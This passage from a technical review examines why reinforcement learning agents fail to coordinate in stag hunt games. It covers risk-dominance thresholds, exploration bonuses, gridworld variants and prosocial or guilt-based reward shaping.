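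Peysakhovich and Lerer had earlier trained pairs of softmax policy gradient agents on a game that pays 2 for hunting together, 1 for foraging and a varying amount g for hunting alone. Agents that cared only about their own rewards did poorly, and the outcome depended on g. The threshold in this game is (1 − g)/(2 − g), so foraging is risk-dominant when g is negative.

### Noisy populations in economics

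Economists had already found that noisy learners tend towards the risk-dominant equilibrium. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob (1993) modelled a population whose members adjust towards the best reply to what everyone else is doing, but occasionally pick an action at random. Enough of these random choices, or mutations, at once can tip the population from one equilibrium to the other, so it never settles permanently.

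Suppose there are 70 players, and hunting the stag is the best reply only when more than 6/7 of the others hunt it. If everyone hunts hares, about 61 players have to switch to the stag by mistake at the same time before the stag becomes the best reply. If everyone hunts the stag, about 11 simultaneous mistakes are enough to make hares the best reply. When mistakes are rare, 61 at once are vastly less likely than 11. As the probability of a mistake approaches zero, the population therefore spends almost all its time hunting hares, even though hunting the stag together gives a higher reward. This makes hunting hares the stochastically stable equilibrium. In a symmetric game with two actions and two strict equilibria, the stochastically stable equilibrium is the risk-dominant one.

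H. Peyton Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, reached the same conclusion for players who respond to a random sample of recent games and sometimes make mistakes. Garrido-Merchán's calculation uses a noisy learning rule from the same family.

These results do not directly explain why two policy gradient learners fail. In the population models, the starting point has no influence in the long run because the population keeps moving between the equilibria. Two learners in a training run normally go to one equilibrium and stay there, so their starting point determines which one they reach. The moves between equilibria in the population models can also take extremely long. Even the easier of the two transitions requires 11 or more of the 70 players to err together, which happens only about once in 8 billion periods if each player errs independently 1 percent of the time.

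Both settings nevertheless depend on the same threshold, p*. When p* is above one half, more starting points lead to the hare than to the stag, and a population needs fewer mistakes to reach the hare. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) defines the risk-dominant strategy as the one with the larger basin of attraction. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that the population results mostly assume many players and rare mutations, but that the same qualitative conclusion holds for many other learning rules.

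Noise can also change the size of the basins. *Altruistic behavior pays, or the importance of fluctuations in evolutionary game theory* simulates populations of 100 and 1,000 players on a stag hunt with payoffs of 6, 5, 1 and 0. The threshold is one half, so the two basins would be equal without noise. Noise enlarged the basin of the safe equilibrium, and the effect remained even in the limit of infinite population size.

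### Relative overgeneralization

Teams whose members all receive the same reward can fail in much the same way, which researchers call relative overgeneralization. Each agent judges an action by its average result over its partners' current behavior, including their random exploration, so an action that is excellent when its partners choose the right actions can look bad.

*Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two agents each choose A, B or C. The shared reward is 3 if both choose A, −6 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. At first, each agent's partner picks each action a third of the time. Choosing A is then worth (3 − 6 − 6)/3 = −3 on average, while B and C are each worth −2. So both agents move away from A, even though choosing it together gives the highest reward.

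Zhu and colleagues calculate that A is the better choice only if the partner picks it with a probability above 2/5. A partner choosing at random among the three actions picks A only a third of the time, so the agents turn away from the best outcome. B and C have identical effects, so removing C would not change what the agents can achieve. But a random partner would then pick A half the time, and A would be the better choice from the start. Agents on a grid have the same problem, because most of their random moves do not contribute to a joint hunt.

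*Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes these agents as adapting too cautiously to noisy or misaligned partners. They are too cautious relative to what the team could achieve, but they are right about their current partners, because A is worse when the partner acts at random. Avoiding A, however, also prevents the partner from learning that A could work.

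The failure can occur without any conflict of interest. In a team with a shared reward, nobody can gain at a partner's expense, and a failed attempt lowers everyone's reward equally. In the stag hunt, by contrast, a player who hunts the stag alone bears the loss.

Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson (2020), in *Deep Coordination Graphs*, studied the problem in a larger game, in which eight agents hunt eight prey on a 10-by-10 grid. The team earns 10 points for each catch, which requires two agents next to the same prey to choose the catch action at the same time. If an agent tries alone, the team receives a penalty.

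"Deep Coordination Graphs" compares several ways of estimating the value of a team's actions. The simplest, VDN, adds up a separate score for each agent's action, so it cannot represent that catching prey is good if a partner does it too and bad otherwise. The paper's own method, the deep coordination graph, can represent this because it adds a score for each pair of agents.

Without a penalty, both methods did equally well. As the penalty grew, VDN became unreliable, and at 1.5 points and above it failed completely. With a penalty of 2 points, VDN and two other methods that choose actions from individual scores earned nothing, while the coordination graph with a score for every pair came close to the best possible result.

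With a reward of 10 and a penalty of 2, an attempt is better than doing nothing if a partner joins in with a probability above 1/6. A partner choosing randomly among six actions picks the right one about that often, but it also has to be next to the same prey, so early attempts fail much more often than they would if only the choice of action mattered.

When only some pairs of agents had their own score, some runs came near the optimum and others earned nothing. Böhmer and colleagues suggest that in the failed runs, the early catches happened to involve pairs without a score. The agents then stopped attempting catches, so they never got the experience that would have corrected them.

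Böhmer and colleagues also compared the coordination graph with VDN on six battle maps from the strategy game StarCraft II, and it had little advantage on most of them. They conclude that relative overgeneralization probably does not arise on those maps. Success there is therefore not evidence that a method overcomes the problem.

### Checking the threshold in published results

The same caution applies to stag hunts, because a method can learn to hunt stag every time if the payoffs make it easy. In *Governing Strategic Dynamics*, Shi, Xie and Li (2025) test an evolutionary method that scores each new policy partly by how well it does against a stable reference opponent. In a stag hunt with payoffs a = 5, b = 3, d = 2 and c = 0, which they describe as high risk and high reward, both players ended up hunting stag in all 30 runs.

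But the threshold is 2/(2 + 2), which is exactly one half, so neither equilibrium is risk-dominant. Plain gradient ascent from uniform starts would reach the stag half the time without any special mechanism. Several of the comparison methods did about that well. Optimistic gradient descent reached the stag in about 60 percent of runs, and fictitious play, in which each player responds to its partner's average past behaviour, did so in 47 percent. LOLA, which takes the partner's learning into account, also ended near one half.

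The simpler version, without the reference opponent and the rest of the control mechanism, also reached the stag in all 30 runs, so the experiment provides no evidence that the mechanism helps in a stag hunt. Shi and colleagues partly credit a rule, used in both versions, that adjusts how widely the method explores. They report that a version without this rule does not converge reliably.

Ordinary deep policy gradient also succeeded in all 30 runs. If each run were a fair coin toss, this would happen less than once in a billion experiments, so something in the implementation must have favoured hunting the stag. Shi and colleagues suspect that this game suits the algorithm. With a threshold of one half, the gradients are zero when both players hunt the stag half the time, so even a slight bias in a learner can decide the outcome of every run.

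Lowering the payoff for hunting alone from 0 to −10 would make the test harder. It would raise the threshold to 6/7, the same as in the mildest game that Tang and colleagues tried, without changing what players earn at either equilibrium.

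## How movement and exploration decide which equilibrium is reached

In a one-shot stag hunt, lowering the payoff for hunting alone makes cooperation harder to learn without changing either equilibrium. On a grid, changing how the stag moves can have the same effect, even if all payoffs stay the same. Untrained agents move almost at random, so nearly all their early rewards come from off-equilibrium play, in which one agent runs into the stag while the other is elsewhere. The movement rules determine how often this happens and how often both agents reach the stag together.

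### Prey that chases and prey that flees

In the Markov Stag Hunt, the stag moves towards the nearest agent. When agents move randomly, they catch it together only if the other agent happens to enter the right cell at the right moment. Usually it doesn't, so the chased agent takes the penalty alone and learns to avoid the stag. According to Peysakhovich and Lerer, this happens even if one of the two agents also values its partner's reward.

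Peysakhovich and Lerer also tried a stag that runs away. The agents never learned to hunt it, because they were unlikely to step on it at the same time while exploring. Peysakhovich and Lerer write that the agents failed "even for reasonably large gore penalties". The "even" is puzzling, since a large penalty makes failure more likely. They may mean large values of the payoff for hunting alone, and therefore mild penalties.

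If the stag flees as fast as the agents approach, they can catch it together only by cornering it, with one agent blocking each of the two ways out. Two agents in random positions occupy those two cells in 2 of 625 cases. Both then have to step into the corner at once, which agents choosing among four moves at random do one time in 16. By this rough calculation, they would make one joint catch in 5,000 steps, even if the stag never left the corner.

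Agents get plenty of experience with a chasing stag, nearly all of it bad, but hardly any with a fleeing one. A smaller penalty would therefore help when the stag chases but do little when it flees.

Harvest is easier because agents can cooperate by accident. An agent that happens to be elsewhere leaves a young plant alone, just as a patient agent would. Suppose plants live for 20 steps on average, are young for 5 of them, and agents rarely pick any. An agent that walks onto a plant at a random moment finds it mature three times in four. When it is mature, both agents get 2 points. If plants are young for 15 steps, the agent finds a mature plant only one time in four. Peysakhovich and Lerer add that once one agent waits, the other easily learns to wait too.

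They also say that the time plants spend young changes the rewards of random play without changing the payoff at either equilibrium. This is only approximately true, because the board holds at most four plants. If plants mature more slowly, patient agents have fewer mature ones to pick and earn less. Still, two games can have nearly the same equilibrium payoffs and lead learners to different equilibria.

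### Exploration bonuses

If agents rarely experience a joint catch, an obvious remedy is to make them explore more. A common method is to add an exploration bonus, or intrinsic reward, to the reward from the game:

r = r_game + β · r_bonus,

where β sets the strength of the bonus. The bonus is large in unfamiliar situations and shrinks as they become familiar.

The simplest exploration bonus uses visit counts. In Monster-Hunt, Tang and colleagues gave each agent a bonus of 0.3/n, where n is the number of times the agent had already made the same observation. Counting works poorly when observations almost never repeat exactly, as with camera images. Random network distillation (RND) replaces the count with a prediction error. One neural network has fixed random weights, and a second network learns to predict its output. The second network predicts well for states like those it has trained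 on and badly for unfamiliar ones, so its error measures novelty.

Two other methods encourage varied behaviour instead of visits to new states. DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need", trains a set of policies without any reward from the game. A separate network predicts which policy an agent is following from the states it visits, and each policy receives a higher reward the easier it is to identify. MAVEN (multi-agent variational exploration) draws a random signal at the start of each episode and shows it to all agents. Their behaviour depends on this signal until the episode ends, and training rewards them for behaving differently under different signals. If both agents learn to hunt under one signal, they hunt together for the whole episode when it is drawn, which almost never happens when agents make independent random moves.

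In Monster-Hunt, Tang and colleagues compared the count-based bonus, MAVEN and DIAYN with their own method, reward randomization, which trains agents under altered payoffs. All three ended with clearly lower rewards than reward randomization. They conclude that policy gradient methods fail to find the risky cooperative strategies even with advanced exploration methods. However, their learning curves are averaged over three runs, which can hide a single run that found a weaker form of cooperation, such as waiting for the monster in a corner. They used RND only in Agar.io, where it sometimes led to cooperation in one of the two settings they tried.

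The comparison with DIAYN may also slightly favour reward randomization, Tang and colleagues' own method. They trained ten policies with DIAYN for 140,000 episodes, played every pair in Monster-Hunt, and trained the highest-scoring pair for another 280,000 episodes on the game's own rewards. For reward randomization, they added a warm-up phase before this last step, in which the agents' estimates of future reward adapt to the new payoffs while their policies stay fixed. They report that this phase makes learning much more stable, but they left it out for DIAYN because the original method does not have one.

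### Why novelty does not bring agents together

An agent in Monster-Hunt observes the positions of both agents, the monster and the two apples, so there are about 4.7 million possible observations. The agents share a cell in only one in 25 of them. A count-based bonus is the same for a new observation whether the agents are together or apart, so nearly all of the available bonus comes from observations where they are apart.

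There are also too many possible observations for the counts to steer agents towards anything in particular. DIAYN received 420,000 episodes of 50 steps in total, and in that time an agent would make each observation fewer than five times on average. A large part of the board's possible arrangements would still be new at the end of training.

DIAYN has a similar weakness. Ten policies that each go to a different part of the board are easy to tell apart, but none of them involves the other agent. Tang and colleagues argue that such methods learn basic movements without learning different strategies. In Monster-Hunt, one of these policies can still lead to cooperation by luck, because if both agents go to the same corner and stay there, the monster will come to them.

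Even if a novelty bonus brought the agents together, it would solve only part of the problem, because it would not make their partners more reliable. In the one-shot stag hunt, agents often catch the stag together early on and still stop hunting it because their partners are unreliable.

One common form of exploration makes partners less reliable. An entropy bonus rewards an agent for keeping its choices random, by adding η times the entropy of its policy to its objective. Entropy is highest when all actions are equally likely. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and −5, two agents at equilibrium then hunt with a probability θ that satisfies

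ln(θ / (1 − θ)) = (7θ − 6) / η.

The right-hand side is the advantage of hunting divided by the strength of the bonus. If η is above about 0.23, no solution has θ above the threshold of 6/7, so the cooperative equilibrium disappears and the only one left is the one in which both agents almost always take hares. That equilibrium easily survives the same amount of randomness, because an agent loses 6 points by hunting alone but only 1 by deserting a joint hunt.

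An entropy bonus can have the opposite effect in other games. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a prisoner's dilemma in which any defection moves the game into a poor state where nobody earns anything. The game then has a 5 percent chance per step of returning to the good state. With patient agents and a weak bonus, about half of the starting policies led to cooperation. With an intermediate bonus, all of them did, because the bonus weakened the agents' preference for defecting. A stronger bonus also weakened cooperation.

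In this game, cooperation is a single action, whereas a joint hunt on a grid takes a coordinated series of actions. Geng and colleagues warn that when cooperation requires such a series, making each action more random may not lead agents to try it more often, and may even disrupt it.

### Exploring as a team

Giving each agent a bonus for what is new to it alone can send the agents in different directions. Toquebiau, Benamar and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Intrinsic Motivation for Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead gave the whole team one bonus based on the combined observations of all agents. An agent that returns to a familiar place can then still earn the bonus if its partner is somewhere new. The bonus multiplies the increase in the combined observation's novelty since the last step, as measured by RND, by how different the observation is from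 everything earlier in the episode.

They added this bonus to QMIX, a learning method for teams that combines a score for each agent's action into an estimate for the whole team. In one task, four agents moving along a line earned a high reward only in a narrow range of joint positions, while a wide range of other positions led them towards a lower reward. The best outcome was found in 8 of 11 runs with the joint bonus, 2 with no bonus, and none with a separate bonus for each agent.

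In a second task, two agents earned 10 points per step for standing on the two red landmarks, 2 for the two blue ones and 1 for the two yellow ones. If only one agent stood on blue or yellow, the team earned 0.5. More than half of the 11 runs with the joint bonus settled on red, compared with two of the runs with separate bonuses. Without a bonus, the agents almost always chose blue.

This is good evidence that a joint bonus helps a team discover a better outcome, but the task involves little risk. If one agent goes to red and the other to blue, the team earns 0.5 instead of the 2 it would earn if both went to blue. By the same calculation as for a stag hunt, red is the better choice if the partner picks it with probability above 1.5/11, or about 14 percent. All the agents in these experiments share one reward, so none of them bears a loss alone.

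A joint bonus might also change less in Monster-Hunt than expected. The agents there see the whole board, so the count-based bonus that Tang and colleagues tried already measured what was new for both agents together. The main difference is that a neural network can treat similar positions alike, while a count treats every exact position as separate.

More recent work mostly refines how teams explore. *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (2025) counts visits using an agent's learned summary of the team's situation and gives a bonus of 1/√n after n visits. After 100 visits, this bonus is a tenth of its first value, whereas a 1/n bonus would be a hundredth. *Intrinsic-Motivation Multi-Robot Social Formation Navigation with Coordinated Exploration* (2025) rewards robots for reaching new joint states and for keeping their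 joint behaviour varied, to counter relative overgeneralization.

Joint novelty becomes harder to measure as teams grow, because the number of possible combined observations multiplies with each agent. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) therefore rewards each agent for its own contribution to the team's exploration. Bonuses can also undo cooperation that agents have already learned, so *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026) limits individual exploration. *Quality-Aware Exploration Budget Allocation for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most methods keep the same β for every agent throughout training, although some agents' bonuses are less informative than others'.

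These methods are for teams with a common goal. They may well make joint catches more frequent early in training, but a selfish agent still has reason to avoid the monster while its partner is unreliable.

Methods of this kind can also fail where there is no risk. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards placed two agents in a gridworld with a locked door for each agent but only one key. An agent gets a small reward for opening its door, and both get a larger one if both doors open, so the first agent has to drop the key after using it. It loses nothing by doing so. Yet MAVEN and eight other algorithms all opened both doors less often than agents acting at random. The agents had difficulty connecting a dropped key with a reward that arrived later and depended on the other agent. Ordinary policy gradient agents beat random play once they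 could observe their own previous action. A failure to cooperate therefore doesn't by itself show that agents are avoiding the risk of relying on a partner.

### Testing whether a gridworld is a stag hunt

A gridworld has no built-in payoff table, so researchers measure an empirical payoff matrix by playing trained cooperators and defectors against each other. Leibo and colleagues introduced this test for sequential social dilemmas in 2017, using two games called Gathering and Wolfpack.

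In Gathering, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam at each other. Two hits remove an agent from the game for a while, which leaves the apples to the other. Agents learned to fire often when apples were scarce and rarely when they were plentiful. Leibo and colleagues took aggressive policies from training with scarce apples and peaceful policies from training with plentiful apples, then matched them against each other. When the resulting payoffs formed a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma.

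In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey, and a capture gives a larger reward if both are nearby. The wolves learned to cooperate in two ways. Either they met first and hunted together, or one found the prey and waited for the other. Depending on the size of the group reward and how near the second wolf had to be, the payoff matrix was a prisoner's dilemma, a game of chicken or a stag hunt.

Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to how hard each behaviour is to learn. Aiming a beam at a moving opponent is harder than collecting apples, and hunting as a pair is harder than hunting alone. A larger network helps agents learn the harder behaviour, which is defection in Gathering and cooperation in Wolfpack. DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, a summary for general readers, also stresses that the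 difficulty of learning a strategy matters as well as its payoff.

An empirical matrix leaves out this difficulty because it describes policies that have finished training. It also depends on which policies the researchers select. Including cooperators that perform poorly lowers the payoff for cooperation and can make the same gridworld look riskier.

### Eight versions of one gridworld

Yasir and colleagues built eight versions of a stag hunt on a 5-by-5 grid to test how much the rules of movement matter. Each board has two agents, a stag and two plants that don't move. The agents see all positions and can move in four directions or stand still. Each agent gets 25 points when they catch the stag together, gets 2 for eating a plant, and loses 1 for meeting the stag alone.

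Each agent gets only one reward or penalty per episode, to keep the game close to a one-shot choice. It then freezes while the other continues, and the episode ends when both have finished. An agent that eats a plant therefore ends its partner's chance of a joint hunt.

The eight versions combine three settings. The agents start in the two upper corners or in random cells, the stag starts in the centre or in a random cell, and the stag moves towards the nearest agent or at random. Yasir and colleagues trained pairs of independent PPO agents on each version, in five runs of 4 million steps each. They inferred the agents' strategies from each pair's combined reward, which is 50 for a joint hunt and 4 if both eat plants.

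| Agents start | Stag starts | Stag chases | Stag moves at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| In corners | In the centre | Hunting and foraging | Foraging |
| At random | In the centre | Hunting and foraging | Foraging |
| In corners | At random | Hunting and foraging | Hunting and foraging |
| At random | At random | Hunting and foraging | Foraging |

The agents learned to hunt in all four versions with a chasing stag, though they never did so every time. With a randomly moving stag, they learned to hunt in only one of the four versions.

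The stag's movement predicts the results better than the overall amount of randomness does. Yasir and colleagues attribute the foraging to complexity, which they define by how much of the game is random, but agents foraged when only the stag's movement was random and hunted when its starting cell was random too. One possible reason is that a stag in the centre starts four steps from each corner, while a random start sometimes puts it closer to both agents.

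This seems to contradict Peysakhovich and Lerer's finding that a chasing stag made hunting hard to learn, but they compared it with Harvest, while Yasir and colleagues compare it with a stag that moves at random. The payoffs also differ. With a partner in a random cell, meeting the stag in Yasir and colleagues' game is worth 25/25 − 24/25 = 0.04 points on average, compared with −1.72 for meeting the monster in Monster-Hunt. Early encounters are still worth less than a plant, but agents do not learn from them that meeting the stag loses points on average. A chasing stag also comes to any two agents that wait together, while agents must follow a randomly moving stag and reach it on the same step.

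### Separating risk from difficulty

Yasir and colleagues checked whether the agents in the three foraging versions just needed more training. They searched for better settings, including an entropy bonus that the first runs lacked, and trained for 48 million steps, but the agents still foraged.

The researchers then removed the reward for plants and subtracted half a point per step, so hunting was the only way to earn anything. After 500 rounds, half the length of the original runs, they restored the original rewards for another 500. The agents now earned far more than foraging yields. This shows the agents could learn to hunt in these versions, but 500 rounds is too short to show that they would keep hunting.

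Yasir and colleagues used both kinds of policy to measure payoff matrices for the three versions. The table gives the first agent's average reward over 5,000 episodes. "Hunter" means a policy that learned to hunt without rewards for plants, and the last column is the cooperation threshold calculated from the other four numbers.

| Version with a randomly moving stag | Two hunters | Hunter with forager | Forager with hunter | Two foragers | p* |
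|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in corners, stag in the centre | 15.29 | 0.49 | 2.02 | 1.98 | 0.10 |
| Agents at random, stag in the centre | 10.76 | 0.45 | 1.95 | 1.93 | 0.14 |
| Agents and stag at random | 8.38 | 0.42 | 1.96 | 1.95 | 0.19 |

All three are stag hunts, because a hunter does best with another hunter and worst with a forager. As with the designed payoffs, the thresholds are far below one half, so hunting is risk-dominant. If agents could choose between these finished policies as if they were two actions, most starting points would lead to hunting.

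The trained hunters caught the stag together in only about 60 percent of episodes. This estimate comes from their average reward of 15.29, given that a successful hunt yields 25 and any other result yields between −1 and 2. In the version where everything is random, the figure is only about 30 percent.

Yasir and colleagues conclude that versions with the same stag hunt matrix can lead to very different strategies. All eight versions have the same designed payoffs, so their experiments show that designed payoffs do not determine what agents learn. However, the researchers measured empirical matrices only for the three versions in which agents foraged, and even these differ considerably. The experiments therefore do not show whether a version that produces hunting and one that produces foraging can have the same empirical matrix.

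In another experiment, Yasir and colleagues replaced the two learners with a single PPO policy that controlled both agents and maximised their combined reward. This controller had no partner to distrust, but it still ended up foraging in the same three versions. This suggests that the agents foraged mainly because a joint hunt was hard to find and carry out. In the versions where hunting did emerge, however, the single controller's results varied much more between runs, and Yasir and colleagues take this as a sign that independent learners cope better with the dilemma.

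A result from one gridworld is therefore weak evidence about stag hunts in general. A method may succeed because the stag's movement made cooperation easy, or fail because the hunt was too hard to learn at any level of risk. The result also depends on the payoffs. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) reports methods that reach the better equilibrium on a 9-by-9 grid. But its payoffs are 4 for a joint hunt, 2 for a hare and 0 for hunting alone, so hunting is the better choice once the partner's probability of hunting exceeds a threshold of exactly one half.

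Running ordinary independent learners and a single controller on the same grid would help tell these explanations apart. So would changing how the prey moves while keeping the payoffs fixed. Exploration bonuses fail in Monster-Hunt, where the monster always chases the nearest agent, but they might not fail if the monster wandered or fled.

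## Making learners care about each other's rewards

Instead of rewarding exploration, a designer can make the agents value each other's success. A prosocial agent gives some weight to its partner's reward:

U = (1 − α) × own reward + α × partner's reward.

Peysakhovich and Lerer call α the agent's level of prosociality. An agent with α = 0 is selfish, one with α = 0.5 counts both rewards equally, and one with α = 1 ignores its own. They mostly recommend values up to 0.5, because an agent in that range gives up some of its own reward only when the combined reward goes up.

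### How sharing rewards lowers the threshold

If both agents choose the same action, they get the same reward and α makes no difference. It matters when one hunts the stag and the other takes a hare. A prosocial agent then values hunting alone at (1 − α)c + αb, and taking the hare at (1 − α)b + αc. Hunting is the better choice if the partner hunts with a probability above

p*(α) = [(d − c) − α(b − c)] / [(a − b) + (d − c)].

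Suppose hunting together gives each agent a reward of 2, foraging gives 1 whatever the partner does, and hunting alone gives −5. The threshold is then 6(1 − α)/7, which falls from 0.857 at α = 0 to 0.429 at α = 0.5. With equal weights, an agent that hunts alone averages its own −5 with its partner's 1 and gets −2. Foraging while the partner hunts also gives −2, compared with 1 for a selfish agent.

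Both agents foraging is still an equilibrium at α = 0.5, because an agent that switches to hunting gets −2 instead of 1. Sharing rewards widens the basin of the cooperative equilibrium but does not remove the safe one.

Weighting both agents' rewards equally brings the threshold below one half in every stag hunt. If only one agent hunts, the outcome has the same value to both, whichever of them hunted. Against a partner who picks at random, this value contributes equally to the expected returns from hunting and foraging, so hunting is better because a is larger than d. Joint hunting therefore becomes risk-dominant however large the penalty is. With a = 4, b = 3, d = 1 and c = −100, for example, the threshold falls from 0.990 to 0.485.

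### What the theorem guarantees

Peysakhovich and Lerer's Theorem 1 states that the basin of joint hunting grows with the prosociality of either player. It also states that if either player's α is high enough, joint hunting is the only equilibrium that attracts learners from the interior, meaning from starts where neither action is certain. The proof finds this level by setting the threshold to zero:

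α* = (d − c) / (b − c).

With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and −5, α* is 0.75. If foraging always gives the same reward (b = d), α* is 1, which only a completely selfless agent reaches. If its partner never hunts, even that agent is indifferent between hunting and foraging, so it has no incentive to start hunting. The second half of the theorem is therefore of little use in such games.

A corollary extends the result to symmetric two-player games with more than two strategies, if all pure equilibria are symmetric and every pair of strategies forms a stag hunt when considered alone. The best equilibrium remains an equilibrium because it maximises the joint reward, and a sufficiently prosocial player removes the other equilibria.

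The theorem does not say how much the basin grows. For exact gradient ascent from uniformly random starts, the method that gave a 4.1 percent chance for two selfish agents also works with different thresholds p₁ and p₂. The boundary between the basins becomes θ₁ + θ₂ = p₁ + p₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the agents' probabilities of hunting. With payoffs of 2, 1, 1 and −5:

| Agents with α = 0.5 | Thresholds | Chance of reaching joint hunting |
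|---|---|---|
| None | 6/7 and 6/7 | 4.1% |
| One | 3/7 and 6/7 | 25.5% |
| Both | 3/7 and 3/7 | 63.3% |

The selfish agent's threshold does not change, but its prosocial partner hunts more readily, which makes hunting safer for both. Peysakhovich and Lerer therefore argue that a designer who controls only one agent, and wants only that agent to do well, may still want to make it prosocial.

The outcome also depends on where the agents start. Two untrained networks that each hunt about half the time have θ₁ + θ₂ close to 1. That is enough to turn them towards the stag if both are prosocial, since their thresholds add up to 6/7, but not if only one is, since the thresholds then add up to 9/7. A single prosocial agent could turn such a pair towards the stag only if the payoff for hunting alone were better than −1.

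### One prosocial agent in a pair or a group

When Peysakhovich and Lerer trained pairs of agents on the one-shot game, making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial, though neither guaranteed the good outcome. The calculation above gives a much larger gap between these two cases when the reward for hunting alone is −5, so this finding may depend on the size of the penalty and the initial policies.

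They then placed five agents on a network, where each agent chose one action per round and played it against all its neighbours. In a star network, where four agents are connected only to a central one, making the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group would hunt. In a fully connected network, a single prosocial agent had little influence.

The threshold helps explain the difference. An outer agent in the star has only one neighbour, so it should hunt as soon as the centre hunts reliably enough. In the fully connected network, every agent has four neighbours, and if p* is 6/7, three certain hunters are not enough to make hunting worthwhile.

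Prosociality did least in the weak-link game, a stag hunt for larger groups that economists have studied in the laboratory. Five players each choose an effort e from 0 to 5, and the player who contributes least determines the result for everyone:

payoff = A × (lowest effort in the group) − e.

When A is above 1, it is an equilibrium for all five agents to choose the same effort level, and the best equilibrium is for everyone to choose 5. Prosocial agents combined their own reward with the group's average. The agents coordinated poorly on the best equilibrium even when all five were prosocial and A was high.

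Suppose A is 4 and the other players choose at random. Raising one's effort by a point always subtracts 1 from one's reward, and adds 4 only if all four others contribute at least as much. The chance of this is 48 percent for a first point, 20 percent for a second and 6 percent for a third, so a selfish player should choose an effort of 1. For a player with α = 0.5, each point subtracts only 0.6 from its objective, because half of the objective spreads the loss over five players. It should choose 2, still far from 5. Every player already receives the same gain from a higher minimum, so prosociality reduces the loss in the objective without increasing the gain.

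### Harvest, the Markov Stag Hunt and Escalation

In the gridworlds, Peysakhovich and Lerer found that making one agent prosocial helped in Harvest but hardly at all in the Markov Stag Hunt. They attribute the difference to random exploration, which often leads agents to mature plants but rarely brings both agents to the stag at once.

In Harvest, an agent with α = 0.5 values a young plant at half a point, whether it or its partner picks it, and a mature plant at 2 points. Unless the board is crowded, the agent therefore loses nothing by waiting, even if its partner picks every young plant. Its selfish partner then has good reason to wait too, because the agent is patient.

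In the Markov Stag Hunt, the partner doesn't gain what a lone agent loses, so counting the partner's reward makes the loss smaller but doesn't cancel it. Even if the stag did no damage, an agent with α = 0.5 would need its partner to join with probability above 1/10, and a partner in a random cell joins with probability only 1/25. Making both agents prosocial helped more, because the agent that the stag isn't chasing then has an extra reason to join, which is to spare its partner the penalty.

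Prosociality also improved coordination in Escalation, where its effect changed smoothly with the size of the penalty. Peysakhovich and Lerer attribute this smooth change to the game's many equilibria, each a little riskier and more rewarding than the one before. In Harvest and the Markov Stag Hunt, by contrast, trained pairs either always cooperated or never did. If an agent looks only one step ahead in Escalation, setting α to 0.5 halves the confidence it needs, for example from 0.90 to 0.45 after ten joint steps.

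The fourth game, Escalation Pong, is a modified version of the Atari game Pong. Both players earn 1 point each time either hits the ball. If one misses, the game ends and the other player loses points in proportion to the length of the rally. A selfish player therefore loses only future points by missing, while a prosocial one also counts its partner's loss. The agents learned from screen images over 380,000 games, and prosocial preferences again led to better coordination.

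Tang and colleagues tested full reward sharing in Monster-Hunt, where it ended with lower rewards than their own method. They conclude that sharing is insufficient for complex games played over time. If the partner is in a random cell, averaging both agents' rewards raises the expected value of meeting the monster from −1.72 to −0.76, so agents still learn at first that the monster is bad. Full sharing also makes the game a team game, which leaves the agents open to relative overgeneralization. In one version of Agar.io, agents that shared rewards fed themselves to each other and rarely hunted together.

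### What prosociality can cost

Outside stag hunts, a selfish partner can exploit a prosocial agent. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent with α = 0.5 values cooperating at 3 if its partner cooperates and 2.5 if its partner defects. It values defecting at 2.5 and 1 in the same two cases. It therefore always cooperates, so a selfish partner defects and gets 5. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports this problem in an experiment with language models. When one agent received the sum of both payoffs, the equilibrium shifted to that agent cooperating and its opponent defecting.

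Peysakhovich and Lerer concede this drawback and two others. Adding a partner's reward makes learning noisier if the agent has little influence on that reward. If the two rewards are independent and vary equally, an agent that weights them equally needs about twice as many games as one that learns only from its own reward to measure the effect of its action on that reward with the same precision.

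The third drawback arises when the partner does not adapt. Suppose the partner hunts 60 percent of the time in the game with payoffs of 2, 1, 1 and −5. That is above the prosocial threshold of 0.429, so the prosocial agent hunts and earns −0.8 on average, whereas foraging would earn it 1. The agent gains from this sacrifice only if it gets the partner to hunt more often.

### Guilt aversion

A prosocial agent always counts its partner's reward. Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, instead penalise an agent only when its partner gets less than expected. The agent keeps one estimate of how likely its partner is to cooperate and another of how likely the partner thinks the agent is to cooperate. From these it calculates φ, the reward it believes its partner expects. Its own reward then becomes

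own reward − θ × max(0, φ − partner's reward),

where θ sets the strength of the "guilt". Despite the name, this is just a penalty for disappointing the partner.

They show that mutual cooperation is the only pure equilibrium if φ is greater than d and

θ > (d − c) / (min(φ, b) − d).

In one experiment the payoffs were 40, 30, 20 and 0, and θ was 200. With these values, an expected reward of just over 20.1 is enough to remove the safe equilibrium. But if the agents keep foraging, each will come to expect only 20, and the penalty for foraging disappears. Removing the safe equilibrium also requires b to be strictly greater than d. If a forager earns the same whatever its partner does, the partner can't bring the forager's reward closer to what it expects by hunting alone, so no amount of guilt removes the safe equilibrium.

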